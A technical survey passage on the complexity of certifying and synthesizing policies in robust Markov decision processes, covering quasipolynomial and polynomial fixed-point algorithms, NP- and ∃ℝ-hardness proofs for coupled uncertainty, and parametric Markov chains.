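Parity games are relevant to synthesis because Suilen and Pérez translate them into robust MDPs with (s,a)-rectangular sets. In a parity game, two players move a token along the arrows of a finite graph forever. Each position has a whole number, and the first player wins if the largest number that comes up infinitely often is even. These games arise in verification, when a specification describes what a program must do over an infinite run.

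The first step of the translation replaces each number k in a game with n positions by a reward of (−n)^k. On a loop that visits no position twice, the largest number then outweighs all the others. With ten positions, a 4 contributes +10,000, and the other nine positions can subtract at most 9,000, if all are 3s. The first player therefore wins exactly when it can keep the long-run average reward positive. The next step replaces the long-run average by a discounted sum, with γ so close to 1 that the best strategies stay the same. Because the rewards are exponentially large, 1 − γ has to be exponentially small. Finally, nature takes the second player's role. U(s, a) contains every distribution over the successors that the second player could choose after each action, so nature can pick any of those successors.

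These instances are extreme because nature controls the next state completely and the horizon is exponentially long. Sets estimated from data usually allow only a limited shift in the probabilities. The reduction rules out an easy proof that synthesis is in P, but it has little bearing on a model with narrow intervals and γ = 0.99. Even in the extreme case, researchers have known since 2017 that parity games can be solved in quasipolynomial time. For the more general stochastic games, and hence for robust MDPs with long horizons, there was no such bound until October 2026.

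### Finding the fixed point without iterating

The advance came from a more general problem, finding the fixed point of a contraction in the maximum norm. This norm, also written ℓ∞, measures the distance between two lists by their largest difference in any entry. The robust Bellman operator T is a γ-contraction in this norm and v* is its fixed point, so any fast method for the general problem also finds v*.

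With one state, bisection can find the fixed point of T. If T(x) is greater than x, the fixed point lies above x, and if T(x) is smaller, it lies below. Each test halves the interval, whatever γ is. With several states, this test can give the wrong direction for an individual state. Suppose two states lead to each other without reward and γ = 0.9, so both true values are 0. T maps the guess (1, 10) to (9, 0.9), raising the first entry even though it was already too high.

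The second entry, which was farther from its true value, did move closer to it. This always happens to the entry with the largest error. If that error is D, applying T reduces it to at most γD. But nobody knows in advance which entry has the largest error.

In 2024, Chen, Li and Yannakakis showed that an approximate fixed point can be found with only polynomially many evaluations of the map, but their method took exponential time to decide where to evaluate it. Feodorov and Haslebacher reduced the total time to subexponential. *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points* (2026) credits them with the first deterministic subexponential algorithm for simple stochastic games, turn-based games in which one player tries to reach a target and the other tries to prevent it.

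Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, reduced the time further. For a map on d coordinates scaled to lie between 0 and 1, their algorithm finds a point within ε of the fixed point in at most

( log( 1/((1 − γ)ε) ) )^(C log² d)

operations and evaluations of the map, where C is a constant. The discount factor now enters through a logarithm. With base-2 logarithms and γ = 1 − 2⁻²⁰, the horizon contributes 20 to the quantity in the outer brackets, where value iteration would pay a factor of about a million.

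The algorithm keeps a cube that contains the fixed point and shrinks it in rounds. If the cube has side length D, each round moves one of the two opposite faces in every coordinate inward by D/8. The fixed point can't be close to both faces, so at least one can always move without excluding the point, and either can if the point is near the middle. About 104 rounds reduce a cube of side 1 to a side of 2⁻²⁰.

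Most of the work is in deciding which face to move. Soleymani and Farina first construct a test that is reliable only when the fixed point is extremely close to a face. The test splits the coordinates into two halves according to the side lengths of the search box, which can differ inside the recursion. It holds each half in turn at the centre of the box and solves the smaller fixed-point problem for the other half. Combining the two solutions gives a direction for every coordinate. A procedure based on AdaBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many weak classifiers, then takes a majority vote over several of these tests to get directions that are reliable within D/8 of a face. Because the number of coordinates halves at each level, the recursion is about log₂ d levels deep.

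Simple stochastic games reduce to this problem, with 1 − γ having polynomially many digits, and their values are fractions whose denominators have a known bound. A close enough approximation therefore determines the exact value, so Soleymani and Farina's algorithm solves the games exactly in quasipolynomial time.

OpenAI independently reached similar bounds for games. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games among the October releases. In a mean-payoff game, the score is the long-run average reward. OpenAI's algorithms use the fact that raising the value of a future position never lowers the value of the current one. Soleymani and Farina's algorithm doesn't need this property or an explicit description of the game. It only needs to evaluate the map, which matters for robust MDPs with too many corners to list.

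### From quasipolynomial to polynomial time

*A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) soon improved on the quasipolynomial bound. It gives a strongly polynomial algorithm for mean-payoff games with a fixed number k of positions where the next move is random, using N^(O(2^k)) operations for a game of size N. The case k = 0 covers deterministic mean-payoff games and, through the translation above, puts parity games in P. Robust MDPs usually involve chance at almost every transition, so k is large and the bound is of little direct use for them.

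One lemma in the proof matters more here. In it, Lu and colleagues prove that an approximate fixed point of any contraction in the maximum norm can be found in time polynomial in the number of coordinates, the digits of accuracy and the digits of 1 − γ. They use the lemma for deterministic games and don't discuss its wider consequences, but Soleymani and Farina had already noted that such an algorithm would put simple stochastic games in P.

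The lemma adapts a construction from OpenAI's paper on linear programming. The algorithm keeps a weighted pool of guesses about where a few coordinates of the fixed point lie. At each step it picks a test point, chosen so that the total weight can't grow, applies the map, and gives more weight to guesses consistent with the direction in which the map moves the point. If the search kept failing, the correct guesses would eventually weigh more than the whole pool, which is impossible.

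The consequence for robust MDPs is a deduction from the contraction property. Take an (s,a)-rectangular problem whose polytopes are given by inequalities with rational coefficients, and scale the values to fit the lemma's cube. Evaluating T once requires solving a small linear program for each state and action. The lemma then gives v* to any polynomial number of digits. Since v* also solves the linear equations for one policy and one corner per row, its entries are fractions with polynomially many digits, and a close enough approximation identifies them exactly. Synthesis is therefore in P, even when γ is part of the input. Suilen and Pérez had shown that it is in NP and left open whether it is in P. With Soleymani and Farina's algorithm in place of the lemma, the same argument would give quasipolynomial time. For KL balls, where v* may be irrational, the argument gives only approximations.

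The polynomial is far too large for practical use. The number of test points in Lu and colleagues' construction grows like d⁶⁰, and with its constants, a two-state model needs more than 10⁴⁰ of them. Policy iteration remains the sensible choice despite its worse guarantee. No one has yet found a practical polynomial-time algorithm, or a strongly polynomial one for arbitrary γ.

The deduction extends partly to s-rectangular sets. When the agent may randomise, the corresponding operator is still a γ-contraction, and a linear program evaluates it at each state, so the best robust value can be approximated in polynomial time. The approximation also yields a policy within any chosen ε of the best, and another linear program can certify that policy. The answer remains uncertain only when the best robust value lies within ε of the threshold. Rounding removes this uncertainty for (s,a)-rectangular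 sets, but it can't for s-rectangular sets because the exact value may be irrational.

### Simultaneous moves without a discount factor

Without discounting, s-rectangular problems become harder in a different way. Suppose a robot has to cross a railway line on which one more train is due. At each step the train arrives with an unknown probability q between 0 and 1. If the robot crosses as the train arrives, it is hit. If it waits while the train passes, it can cross safely afterwards. If it waits and no train comes, it faces the same choice again. The same q affects both actions, so the uncertainty set is s-rectangular.

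A robot that always waits never gets across if q = 0. One that crosses with probability 0.01 at each step succeeds with probability at least 0.99 for every q, and smaller crossing probabilities bring this guarantee as close to 1 as desired. No policy guarantees exactly 1, because a robot that ever crosses before the train has passed may be hit for some q. In larger problems, a near-optimal policy may need probabilities as small as 2^(−2^n), which take exponential space to write as ordinary fractions.

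*The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) studies these games for reachability probabilities and long-run averages. Asadi and Chatterjee prove that approximating the value is in TFNP, the class of search problems whose solutions always exist and can be checked in polynomial time. Deciding whether the value is at least α + ε or at most α − ε, given that one of these holds, is in NP ∩ coNP. Earlier methods could store near-optimal strategies compactly in floating-point form, but checking one required an oracle for NP problems. The fast algorithms for contractions don't help here, because the discount factors that approximate these games can be so close to 1 that 1 − γ has exponentially many digits.

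Deciding exactly whether the value is at least α is in ∃ℝ ∩ co-∃ℝ and is PosSLP-hard. PosSLP is the problem of deciding whether the number produced by a given list of additions, subtractions and multiplications, starting from 1, is positive. Repeated squaring can produce numbers with exponentially many digits, so carrying out the operations directly can take exponential time.

These results carry over to s-rectangular reachability problems when the sets U(s) are convex and the input lists their corners. Nature's moves in the game are the corners. Conversely, each move of the opponent in a concurrent game defines one row for every action of the agent, so the hardness result carries over too. The best guarantee is the same whether nature is static or dynamic, because nature can come arbitrarily close to its best result with a memoryless strategy, which amounts to a single table in U. For long-run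 averages, the results apply only to dynamic nature, because near-optimal play may need unlimited memory, which static nature doesn't have. When the sets are given by inequalities, the game may be exponentially larger than the input, so the upper bounds don't transfer automatically.

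## Uncertainty coupled across states: why certification becomes NP-hard

Many unknown quantities affect several states at once. For example, an agent may flip the same coin at several points in a run without knowing its bias. Junges, Katoen and colleagues (2020), in *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, point out that interval models let the bias vary with the agent's memory at each flip, which is unrealistic. Statistical estimation can also couple states. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*, note that for large samples the smallest confidence sets are ellipsoids around the estimated table. Such a set limits the total error, so a large error in one row leaves less room for errors in the others.

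Coupled sets exclude implausible models, so they often allow better guarantees than independent ones. The drawback is that certification becomes coNP-hard, even for polytopes.

### One parameter, two states

Suppose an agent starts in room A or room B and makes a single decision, and the payoffs in both rooms depend on the same unknown p between 0 and 1. In A, the agent wins 1 with probability 1 − p, whatever it does. In B, it can decline and get nothing, or it can gamble, winning 1 with probability p and losing 1 otherwise. The gamble is worth 2p − 1 on average.

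If the agent is sure to start in B, it should decline, because at p = 0 the gamble always loses. Now suppose a fair coin decides where it starts. If the agent always declines in B, its worst case is p = 1, where it earns nothing in either room. If it gambles half the time in B, it earns

½(1 − p) + ½ · ½(2p − 1) = ¼

for every p, and no policy guarantees more. The gamble pays off exactly when A pays badly, so it works as insurance.

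The best action in B therefore depends on whether the agent might have started in A. In a set of notes, Grand-Clément uses a version of this example to show that a coupled problem may have no policy that is best for every starting distribution. The robust Bellman equation cannot represent this dependence because it gives each state a single worst-case value. It combines the worst p for A (1) with the worst p for B (0), and the result is 0 instead of ¼.

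Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, determined when the equation for a fixed memoryless policy gives the correct robust value for every such policy and all rewards, starting distributions and discount factors. A closed convex U must be s-rectangular for this to hold. When rewards don't depend on the next state, a few other families also work, including some factor models.

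For polytopes the proof is short. Each possible transition has a weight, and each state has a sum, which is the total of the weighted probabilities of the transitions that leave it. The equation is always correct only if, for every choice of weights, a single table in U minimises all the sums at once. For any choice of one corner from each state's set of possible rows, some weights make each chosen corner the only minimiser at its state. The table that minimises all the sums must then consist of exactly those corners, so U contains every combination of corners. Because U is convex, it also contains every combination of rows, which is the definition of s-rectangularity.

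Grand-Clément and his coauthors also show that, for a coupled U, the solution of the equation is the robust value over the smallest s-rectangular set containing U, which is also the value against dynamic nature. Certification against dynamic nature therefore still takes polynomial time when U is a coupled polytope. Certification is hard against static nature, even though it is the weaker opponent, because its choices at different states must jointly belong to U.

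Nature's problem also stops being convex. With independent rows, nature minimises a linear function at each state, so a point that no small change can improve is a true minimum. With coupled rows, it has to minimise the value of the whole run, which contains products of unknowns. In the first two-gate example the value was p(1 − p), which falls in both directions from p = 0.5. A search that starts at p = 0.45 and moves downhill stops at 0.4 without trying 0.6. The two ends are equally bad there, but in general one can be much worse. Long-run averages have the same difficulty. *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces it to the long-run distribution over states, which is not a convex function of the transition table.

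### Gate pairs that encode a puzzle

A larger version of the gate example gives a complete hardness proof. Take n pairs of gates, and let a random draw send the agent to each pair with probability 1/n. The first gate of pair i opens with probability xᵢ and the second with probability 1 − xᵢ. The agent reaches the goal only if both open. The model has 2n + 3 states and one action, so the agent has nothing to decide. Its success probability is

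V(x) = (1/n) Σ xᵢ(1 − xᵢ)

Nature picks x from [0,1]ⁿ, subject to some linear constraints. The transition probabilities depend linearly on x, so U is a convex polytope.

No term of the sum can be negative, and xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) is zero only if xᵢ is 0 or 1. The success probability V is therefore 0 exactly when every xᵢ is 0 or 1. If the constraints have such a solution, the worst case is 0. Otherwise, V is positive at every point of the polytope, and so is its minimum, because a continuous function attains its minimum on a closed, bounded set.

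For example, suppose there are three pairs and the only constraint is

3x₁ + 5x₂ + 6x₃ = 8

The point (1, 1, 0) satisfies it, because 3 + 5 = 8. Nature picks this point, one gate in every pair stays shut, and the agent never succeeds.

Now replace the 8 by 7. No selection from 3, 5 and 6 adds up to 7, so at least one xᵢ must be a fraction. V is concave, which means that its minimum over a polytope lies at a corner. A corner of this set has at most one fractional coordinate, since there is only one equation besides the limits 0 and 1. There are six corners:

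| Corner | Value of x(1 − x) at the fractional coordinate | Success probability |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 4/5, 0) | 0.16 | 0.053 |
| (0, 1/5, 1) | 0.16 | 0.053 |
| (2/3, 1, 0) | 0.222 | 0.074 |
| (1/3, 0, 1) | 0.222 | 0.074 |
| (1, 0, 2/3) | 0.222 | 0.074 |
| (0, 1, 1/3) | 0.222 | 0.074 |

The worst case is 0.16/3, or about 0.053. At all six corners, every small step that respects the constraint raises the success probability, so a downhill search can stop at any of them, although only two are worst cases. The robust Bellman equation doesn't help either, because it gives 0 for both constraints. It lets nature shut the first gate of every pair by using a different x each time.

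The subset-sum problem asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target, and it is NP-complete. Deciding whether nature can push the success probability to 0 is therefore NP-hard, even with one constraint. But subset sum is only hard when the numbers are huge. If the target is 7 million, a computer can still go through the list once and keep a table of all the sums it can reach.

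3-SAT gives a proof that works with small numbers. Let xᵢ = 1 stand for "true" and xᵢ = 0 for "false", and turn each clause into an inequality. For example, "x₁ is true, or x₂ is true, or x₃ is false" becomes

x₁ + x₂ + (1 − x₃) ≥ 1

The 0/1 solutions of these inequalities are exactly the assignments that satisfy the formula. Ordinary linear programming can't determine whether a 0/1 solution exists, because setting every xᵢ to ½ always satisfies the inequalities.

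This version also leaves a gap between the two possible answers. Suppose the formula has no satisfying assignment, and take any x that nature may choose. Round each xᵢ to the nearer of 0 and 1. The rounded point violates some clause, so all three terms of that clause's inequality are at most ½ at the original x. They add up to at least 1, so one of them is at least ⅓. The corresponding xᵢ lies between ⅓ and ⅔, and xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) is at least 2/9. The worst-case success probability is therefore 0 if the formula is satisfiable and at least 2/(9n) if it isn't. Any algorithm that certifies policies at level 2/(9n) also solves 3-SAT.

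The proof doesn't depend on gates that are certain to open or stay shut. Let each xᵢ range only from 0.4 to 0.6, as in the first gate example, and write xᵢ = 0.4 + 0.2zᵢ with z in [0,1]ⁿ. Then

V = 0.24 + 0.04 · (1/n) Σ zᵢ(1 − zᵢ)

If the linear constraints apply to z, the worst case is exactly 0.24 when they have a 0/1 solution and higher when they don't. For example, it is about 0.2421 with the constraint 3z₁ + 5z₂ + 6z₃ = 7, which has no 0/1 solution. The same calculation works for intervals of any width w around ½, so the problem is NP-hard however narrow the intervals are. But all the possible values lie within w²/4 of one another, which is 0.01 here, so someone who can accept an error of that size doesn't need to determine whether a 0/1 solution exists.

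### The 2013 theorem and approximate answers

Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem proved the standard hardness theorem in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2013). As Li and colleagues state it, for any memoryless policy, it is strongly NP-hard to decide whether the worst-case value over a non-rectangular polyhedral uncertainty set exceeds a given number α. The values are expected discounted costs, so a worst case above α means that the policy is unsafe. "Strongly" means that the problem stays hard when all the numbers in the input are small, as in the 3-SAT version of the gates. The models in the proof have a single action and so allow only one policy, which is why "for any memoryless policy" doesn't mean that every policy in every model is hard to check.

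The proof starts from 0/1 integer programming, the problem of deciding whether some x in {0,1}ⁿ satisfies Fx ≤ g and cᵀx ≤ ζ, where the matrix F, the vectors g and c, and the bound ζ all have integer values. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the construction, which has three states for each variable, one additional state and a terminal state. Nature picks a vector ξ from [0,1]ⁿ with Fξ ≤ g. A reward M, far larger than the entries of c, penalizes fractional values so heavily that nature's best choice is close to a 0/1 vector, and rounding it recovers x.

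The gate pairs use the same idea but don't need M. The condition cᵀx ≤ ζ is a linear constraint, so we can add it to the others. Nature's only objective is then to avoid fractions. Discounting doesn't affect the gates either. If the agent earns 1 on reaching the goal, which happens on the third move, the discounted value is γ² times the success probability.

An approximate answer would often be good enough, but Li and colleagues conclude from the theorem that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute the robust value to within ε in time polynomial in the input size and log(1/ε). Here log(1/ε) is proportional to the number of digits of accuracy. They add that the best one can realistically hope for is a running time polynomial in 1/ε.

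For general polytopes, no algorithm can guarantee an estimate within ε in time polynomial in the input size and 1/ε, unless P = NP. In the 3-SAT version, an estimate with an error below 1/(9n) is enough to tell satisfiable formulas from unsatisfiable ones. Since 1/ε is then only about 9n, such an algorithm would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

The PCP theorem leads to a stronger conclusion. It implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment violates at least a fixed fraction of the clauses, even when each variable appears in at most five clauses. In the gate model, every clause that the rounded point violates contains a variable between ⅓ and ⅔, and each such variable appears in at most five of these clauses. If every assignment violates at least a fixed fraction of the clauses, a fixed fraction of the pairs must therefore contribute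 at least 2/9 each. The worst case is thus either 0 or above some constant that doesn't shrink as n grows, so even approximating it to within a small fixed error is NP-hard.

### A hard set with simple constraints

The constraints in these proofs encode a puzzle directly, but certification can also be hard with much simpler constraints. Grand-Clément presents a proof of this by Joel Goh and coauthors. A robot moves through a building with N rooms, and a fixed list of doors determines which moves are possible. From each room, the probabilities of moving to each other room or staying put add up to 1, as always. The probabilities of entering each room from all the others, or of staying there, must also add up to 1. So if the robot is equally likely to be in any room now, it will be equally likely to be in any room after the next step.

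Minimising a linear function over the set defined by these constraints is the classical assignment problem, which has fast algorithms. Suppose the robot starts in room 0 and earns 1 each time it is there, including at the start. In the worst case, it returns as rarely as possible.

The constraints imply that the average time between visits to room 0 is at most N steps. Because of discounting, variation around a given average increases the expected total, since early returns add more than late ones take away. The lowest conceivable value is therefore the one for a robot that returns after exactly N steps every time:

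1 + γᴺ + γ²ᴺ + … = 1/(1 − γᴺ)

With five rooms and γ = 0.9, this is about 2.44.

If a round trip through the building visits every room exactly once, nature can send the robot around it forever and reach this value. Conversely, suppose some table reaches this value. By Birkhoff's theorem, the table is a weighted average of deterministic tables that use only existing doors and give each room exactly one successor and one predecessor. If one of these tables brought the robot back to room 0 in fewer than N steps, the averaged table would also have some chance of doing so. But every return under the averaged table takes exactly N steps, so each deterministic table describes a round trip through all N rooms.

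Nature can therefore reach the bound only if the building has such a round trip. Deciding whether it does is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-complete. Only the condition on entering probabilities couples the rows. Without it, the uncertainty set would be rectangular and certification would be easy.

### Why safe policies may lack short proofs

In all these constructions the NP-hard task is to find a model that makes the policy fail, so certification is coNP-hard.

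A regulator might accept a slow computation by the developer if it produced a certificate that anyone could check quickly. For independent polytopes, the multipliers in the linear program are such a certificate. But if every safe policy under coupled uncertainty had a proof of polynomial length that a computer could check in polynomial time, NP would equal coNP, which hardly anyone expects. Translating any unsatisfiable formula into gate pairs gives an agent whose only policy is safe at level 2/(9n). A short proof of that policy's safety would also prove that the formula is unsatisfiable, so every problem in coNP would have short proofs for its "yes" answers.

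Particular safe policies can still have short proofs. If the constraint on the gates is 4x₁ + 6x₂ + 10x₃ = 9, no 0/1 solution exists, because the left side would be even and the right side is odd. The same argument works for a thousand even coefficients. But we know of no kind of short argument that works for every safe policy. For one equation with n coefficients, listing the corners always works, but there can be up to n · 2ⁿ⁻¹ of them, which is about 16 billion when n = 30.

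For gate pairs, an unsafe policy at least has a short refutation, because the worst model is a corner of the polytope. This can fail when parameters appear in more places. A row of gates multiplies probabilities, and a random draw among several rows averages the products. Complements supply the minus signs, since

−xy = (1 − x)y + (1 − y) − 1

Up to scaling and an added constant, the success probability can therefore be any polynomial in the unknown parameters. Junges and colleagues prove that it is ∃ℝ-complete to decide whether some choice of parameters brings a reachability probability down to τ or below, which makes the problem as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in many variables has a real root. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a catalogue of such problems, lists the version for chains without loops and a threshold of ½. A policy is unsafe at level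 τ if some choice of parameters brings its success probability strictly below τ, and Junges and colleagues prove that deciding this is NP-hard.

The parameters that bring the probability down to exactly τ may be irrational, so in general there is no known short proof for either a yes or a no answer to whether the probability can fall to τ or below.

### What the theorem leaves open

These results concern the hardest instances as the number of unknown parameters grows. If that number is fixed, the running time is quite different. Integer programming and satisfiability solvers often handle thousands of variables, and the theorem does not prevent them from doing equally well on the coupled sets that engineers use. A fast method for every input is less likely, because translating a 3-SAT formula into a certification problem hardly enlarges it. An algorithm that certified every coupled polytope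 of input length L in time 2^(L^0.99) would solve long 3-SAT formulas faster than any known method.

Structured sets need separate treatment because a set can be coupled without being able to encode a puzzle. Kumar and colleagues study a single ball around the whole estimated table, for example all tables whose squared errors add up to at most β². They argue that the 2013 proof doesn't apply to such sets, because it needs many linear constraints and a ball has only one constraint, on the total error. For the L1 ball, the closest counterpart is an integer program that limits how many variables may equal 1, which can be solved by sorting the costs and adding up the smallest ones.

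They also argue that the reduction needs a large uncertainty set, whereas the sets used in practice are small. For polytopes, the reduction also works with small sets, because rescaling the gates keeps the problem NP-hard at any width, although the gap between the two answers shrinks. The argument about the number of constraints is sounder, but it shows only that one particular hardness proof fails for balls, and another proof might still succeed.

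Kumar and his coauthors' method doesn't settle the matter. They show that the worst-case table differs from the estimate by a matrix of rank one, meaning that all rows shift in the same direction by different amounts. This reduces certification to a bisection search. With Euclidean balls, each step of the search has to maximise the length of Ab over all vectors b of bounded length with no negative entries, where A is a matrix computed from the model. For arbitrary matrices this step is NP-hard, because it includes the known NP-hard problem of deciding whether a quadratic form can be negative when all its variables are at least zero. The step may be easier for the matrices that come from MDPs, but Kumar and his coauthors don't prove this.

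Instead they approximate the maximum with eigenvectors, and they prove that the squared length they find is at least half the true maximum. In their test with 100 dimensions, the approximation reached 16.44, while a slower general-purpose optimiser found 17.19. This error is unsafe for certification because underestimating the worst-case damage means overestimating the robust value.

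## A fixed number of unknown parameters

The hardness proofs for coupled uncertainty need more unknown parameters as the encoded puzzle grows. An engineer's model may have thousands of states, but its transition probabilities often depend on only two or three quantities that haven't been measured exactly, such as a friction coefficient or a component's failure rate. For any fixed number of such unknowns, certification is in P, even though the uncertainty is coupled.

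In a parametric MDP, the transition probabilities are polynomials in some parameters, and U is the set of ordinary MDPs given by the allowed parameter values. Fixing a memoryless policy removes the agent's choices and leaves a parametric Markov chain, so certifying the policy means analyzing this chain. Junges and colleagues give the example of a method that imitates a six-sided die by flipping two coins in turn. The specification requires a "two" with probability above 3/20. Fair coins produce it with probability 1/6, but coins that land heads with probabilities 2/5 and 7/10 produce it with probability 1/10. Each coin's bias affects the transition probabilities in several states, so those probabilities can't vary independently.

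Most of the results concern simple models, in which every transition probability is a constant, a parameter x, or 1 − x. If transition probabilities can be arbitrary polynomials in the parameters, even deciding whether any parameter values produce valid probabilities is ∃ℝ-hard.

### Eliminating states

Suppose a delivery robot leaves a dock, climbs a ramp and turns through a doorway. Its tyres have an unknown grip x, which helps on the ramp but makes the wheels jam in the doorway. The robot climbs the ramp with probability x and otherwise slides back to the dock. It then gets through the doorway with probability 1 − x and otherwise jams, and somebody carries it back to the dock. Each time it leaves the dock, its motor fails permanently with probability y.

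State elimination turns this chain into a formula for the success probability. It removes one state at a time and replaces every path through that state by a direct transition. Without the doorway, the robot gets from the ramp to its goal with probability x(1 − x) and returns to the dock with probability 1 − x + x². Without the ramp, only the dock is left, with three possible outcomes:

- success, with probability (1 − y)x(1 − x)
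- motor failure, with probability y
- a return to the dock, with probability (1 − y)(1 − x + x²)

The robot may return any number of times. If q is the probability of a return, we multiply the probability of success by 1 + q + q² + …, which equals 1/(1 − q). The result is

f(x, y) = (1 − y)x(1 − x) / [y + (1 − y)x(1 − x)]

If x lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.01 and 0.05, the worst case is y = 0.05 with x at either end of its range, and the robust value is about 0.82. Treating the grip on the ramp and the grip in the doorway as independent would give only 0.75.

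The same procedure works for every chain. Removing a state s adds P(r, s)P(s, t)/(1 − P(s, s)) to the probability of moving from r to t, for every predecessor r and successor t of s. This is Gaussian elimination, the usual method for solving linear equations, applied to formulas instead of numbers. The result is always a rational function, a ratio of two polynomials.

The formula can fail when a transition probability drops to zero. With y = 0, the robot succeeds with probability 1 for every x strictly between 0 and 1. If x is also 0, it slides down the ramp forever and never succeeds, while the formula gives 0/0. Junges and colleagues therefore treat the parameter values that keep every transition possible as a separate case. In a simple model with k parameters, each parameter is 0, 1 or strictly in between, so there are at most 3ᵏ cases, each with its own formula.

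These cases are enough to decide whether the agent reaches its goal with probability exactly 1, because the answer depends only on which transitions are possible. If all parameters lie strictly between 0 and 1, checking the case where every parameter is ½ is enough. If parameters may also equal 0 or 1 and their number is not fixed, deciding whether some choice of values brings the probability below 1 is NP-complete.

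### How large the formula becomes

For a simple chain with n states, the numerator and denominator have degree at most n. A polynomial of degree 1,000 can have 1,001 terms with one parameter, about 500,000 with two, 168 million with three and about 3 × 10²³ with ten. For a fixed number k of parameters, the number of terms grows roughly like nᵏ, which is polynomial in n, but it grows exponentially when k increases along with the model.

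Such growth already happens in very plain chains. Suppose a route has k stages, and at each stage a fair coin decides whether the agent must pass a gate that opens with probability xᵢ. The success probability is

(½ + ½x₁)(½ + ½x₂) ⋯ (½ + ½xₖ)

Multiplying this out gives 2ᵏ terms, more than a billion for 30 stages. The factored version is short, and for any chain one can avoid the expansion by storing intermediate results. But a compact formula is of limited help, because one still has to find its minimum over all the parameters.

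When k is fixed, certification takes two polynomial-time steps. The first computes the rational function, whose coefficients and exponents need only linearly more bits than those in the chain, according to *On the Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2019). The second decides whether the function falls below τ anywhere in the allowed region. General algorithms can do this in polynomial time when the number of real unknowns is fixed. For the robot and τ = 0.8, the function falls below τ when (1 − y)x(1 − x) < 4y. This inequality has no solution in the given ranges, so the policy is safe at level 0.8.

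The exponent of that polynomial grows with k, so membership in P is little guarantee of a practical running time with more than a few parameters. In 2020, Junges and colleagues reported that general solvers for real arithmetic still performed worse than methods that split the parameter region and bound the probability on each piece.

### When the agent has choices

When the number of parameters is fixed, finding a memoryless deterministic policy that meets the threshold is in NP because, as with independent polytopes, the policy itself is a short proof. The argument doesn't cover randomised policies, because their action probabilities are additional real unknowns whose number grows with the size of the model.

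Junges and colleagues study a different order of play, in which nature sets the parameters first and the agent then chooses a policy knowing them. They ask whether some parameter values keep every policy below τ. If no such values exist, an informed agent can always reach τ, but an agent that has to commit to one policy in advance may do worse. With the two side-by-side gates, which open with probabilities p and 1 − p, an informed agent picks the better one and succeeds with probability at least 0.5. Committing to one gate in advance guarantees a success probability of only 0.4. The informed agent's worst case is therefore an upper bound on the best robust value.

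For a fixed number of parameters, this question is in NP. As proof that some parameter values make every policy fall short of τ, Junges and colleagues use a policy that is optimal at those values, because the values themselves may be irrational. A polynomial-time algorithm can then check whether there are parameters at which this policy is optimal and still falls short of τ. Junges and colleagues don't know whether the problem is NP-hard, even with a single parameter.

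When the number of parameters isn't fixed, the agent's choices can force nature to satisfy several conditions at once. Given polynomials f₁, …, fₘ, one can build a chain for each fᵢ whose success probability is below ½ exactly when fᵢ is negative. The agent first chooses which chain to enter. To keep the success probability of every policy below ½, nature must therefore choose parameter values that make all m polynomials negative, and deciding whether such values exist is ∃ℝ-hard. The table lists the results of Junges and colleagues, except that the second entry in the last column also uses an argument given below.

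| Do some parameter values make … | Fixed number of parameters | Any number |
|---|---|---|
| a chain succeed with probability at most τ? | P | ∃ℝ-complete |
| a chain succeed with probability below τ? | P | ∃ℝ-complete |
| some policy in an MDP succeed with probability at most τ? | NP | ∃ℝ-complete |
| every policy in an MDP succeed with probability below τ? | NP | ∃ℝ-complete |

### Worst models that nobody can write down

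A problem can be NP-hard even if a short list of fractions always describes the worst model. In the gate pairs that encode 3-SAT, for example, nature need only choose 0 or 1 for each gate. ∃ℝ-completeness means nobody can rely on such a description in general.

One parameter is enough to produce an irrational worst case. Suppose a sensor fires only if two components both work, each with probability p. An agent reads the sensor twice and succeeds if the readings agree. Its success probability is

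p⁴ + (1 − p²)² = ½ + 2(p² − ½)²

The minimum is exactly ½, reached only at p = 1/√2, or about 0.707. At p = 0.7 the value is 0.5002, and no rational p gives exactly ½. The short description "the positive solution of 2p² = 1" still identifies the worst case, and a computer can check it easily.

With more parameters, the exact values at the minimum can become very complex. Suppose x₀ = ½ and each further parameter is the square of the one before. After 30 squarings, the last parameter is 2 to the power −2³⁰, which takes about a billion binary digits to write out. If each parameter is instead the square root of the one before, the last one is not a root of any nonzero integer polynomial of degree below 2³⁰. A chain can enforce such equations because its success probability can equal the sum of their squared errors, up to scaling and an added constant, so the minimum is where every error is zero.

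Solvers for satisfiability and integer programming search among candidates with short descriptions. A polynomial-time translation of every ∃ℝ problem into input for these solvers would show that ∃ℝ equals NP, which nobody has proved.

Certification needs a separate argument, because a policy is unsafe only if its success probability can fall strictly below τ. If a strict inequality has a solution, it also has a rational one, because the inequality still holds after a small enough change to the solution. The NP-hardness proof by Junges and colleagues did not settle the exact complexity class for this case.

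Repeated squaring closes this gap. Start with a polynomial f that is never negative when all its variables lie between 0 and 1. Deciding whether f has a zero in that region is ∃ℝ-hard. If it has none, its minimum there is at least 2 to the power −2ᵐ, for some m that is polynomial in the input length. Now add variables y₀, …, yₘ between 0 and 1 and define

g = f + 16[(y₀ − ⅛)² + Σ (yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ²)²] − yₘ²

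If f has a zero, then at that zero, setting y₀ = ⅛ and making each later yᵢ the exact square of the one before gives g the value −yₘ², which is negative. If f has no zero, g is positive everywhere, because either the yᵢ stay close enough to the exact squares that yₘ² is smaller than the minimum of f, or one of them deviates so far that the penalty outweighs yₘ². A chain that represents g can fall below its threshold exactly when f has a zero. Deciding whether a policy is unsafe is therefore ∃ℝ-complete. The catalogue *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* mentions a hardness proof by Kiefer and Tang for another MDP problem. That proof also starts from a strict inequality for one polynomial on a bounded region.

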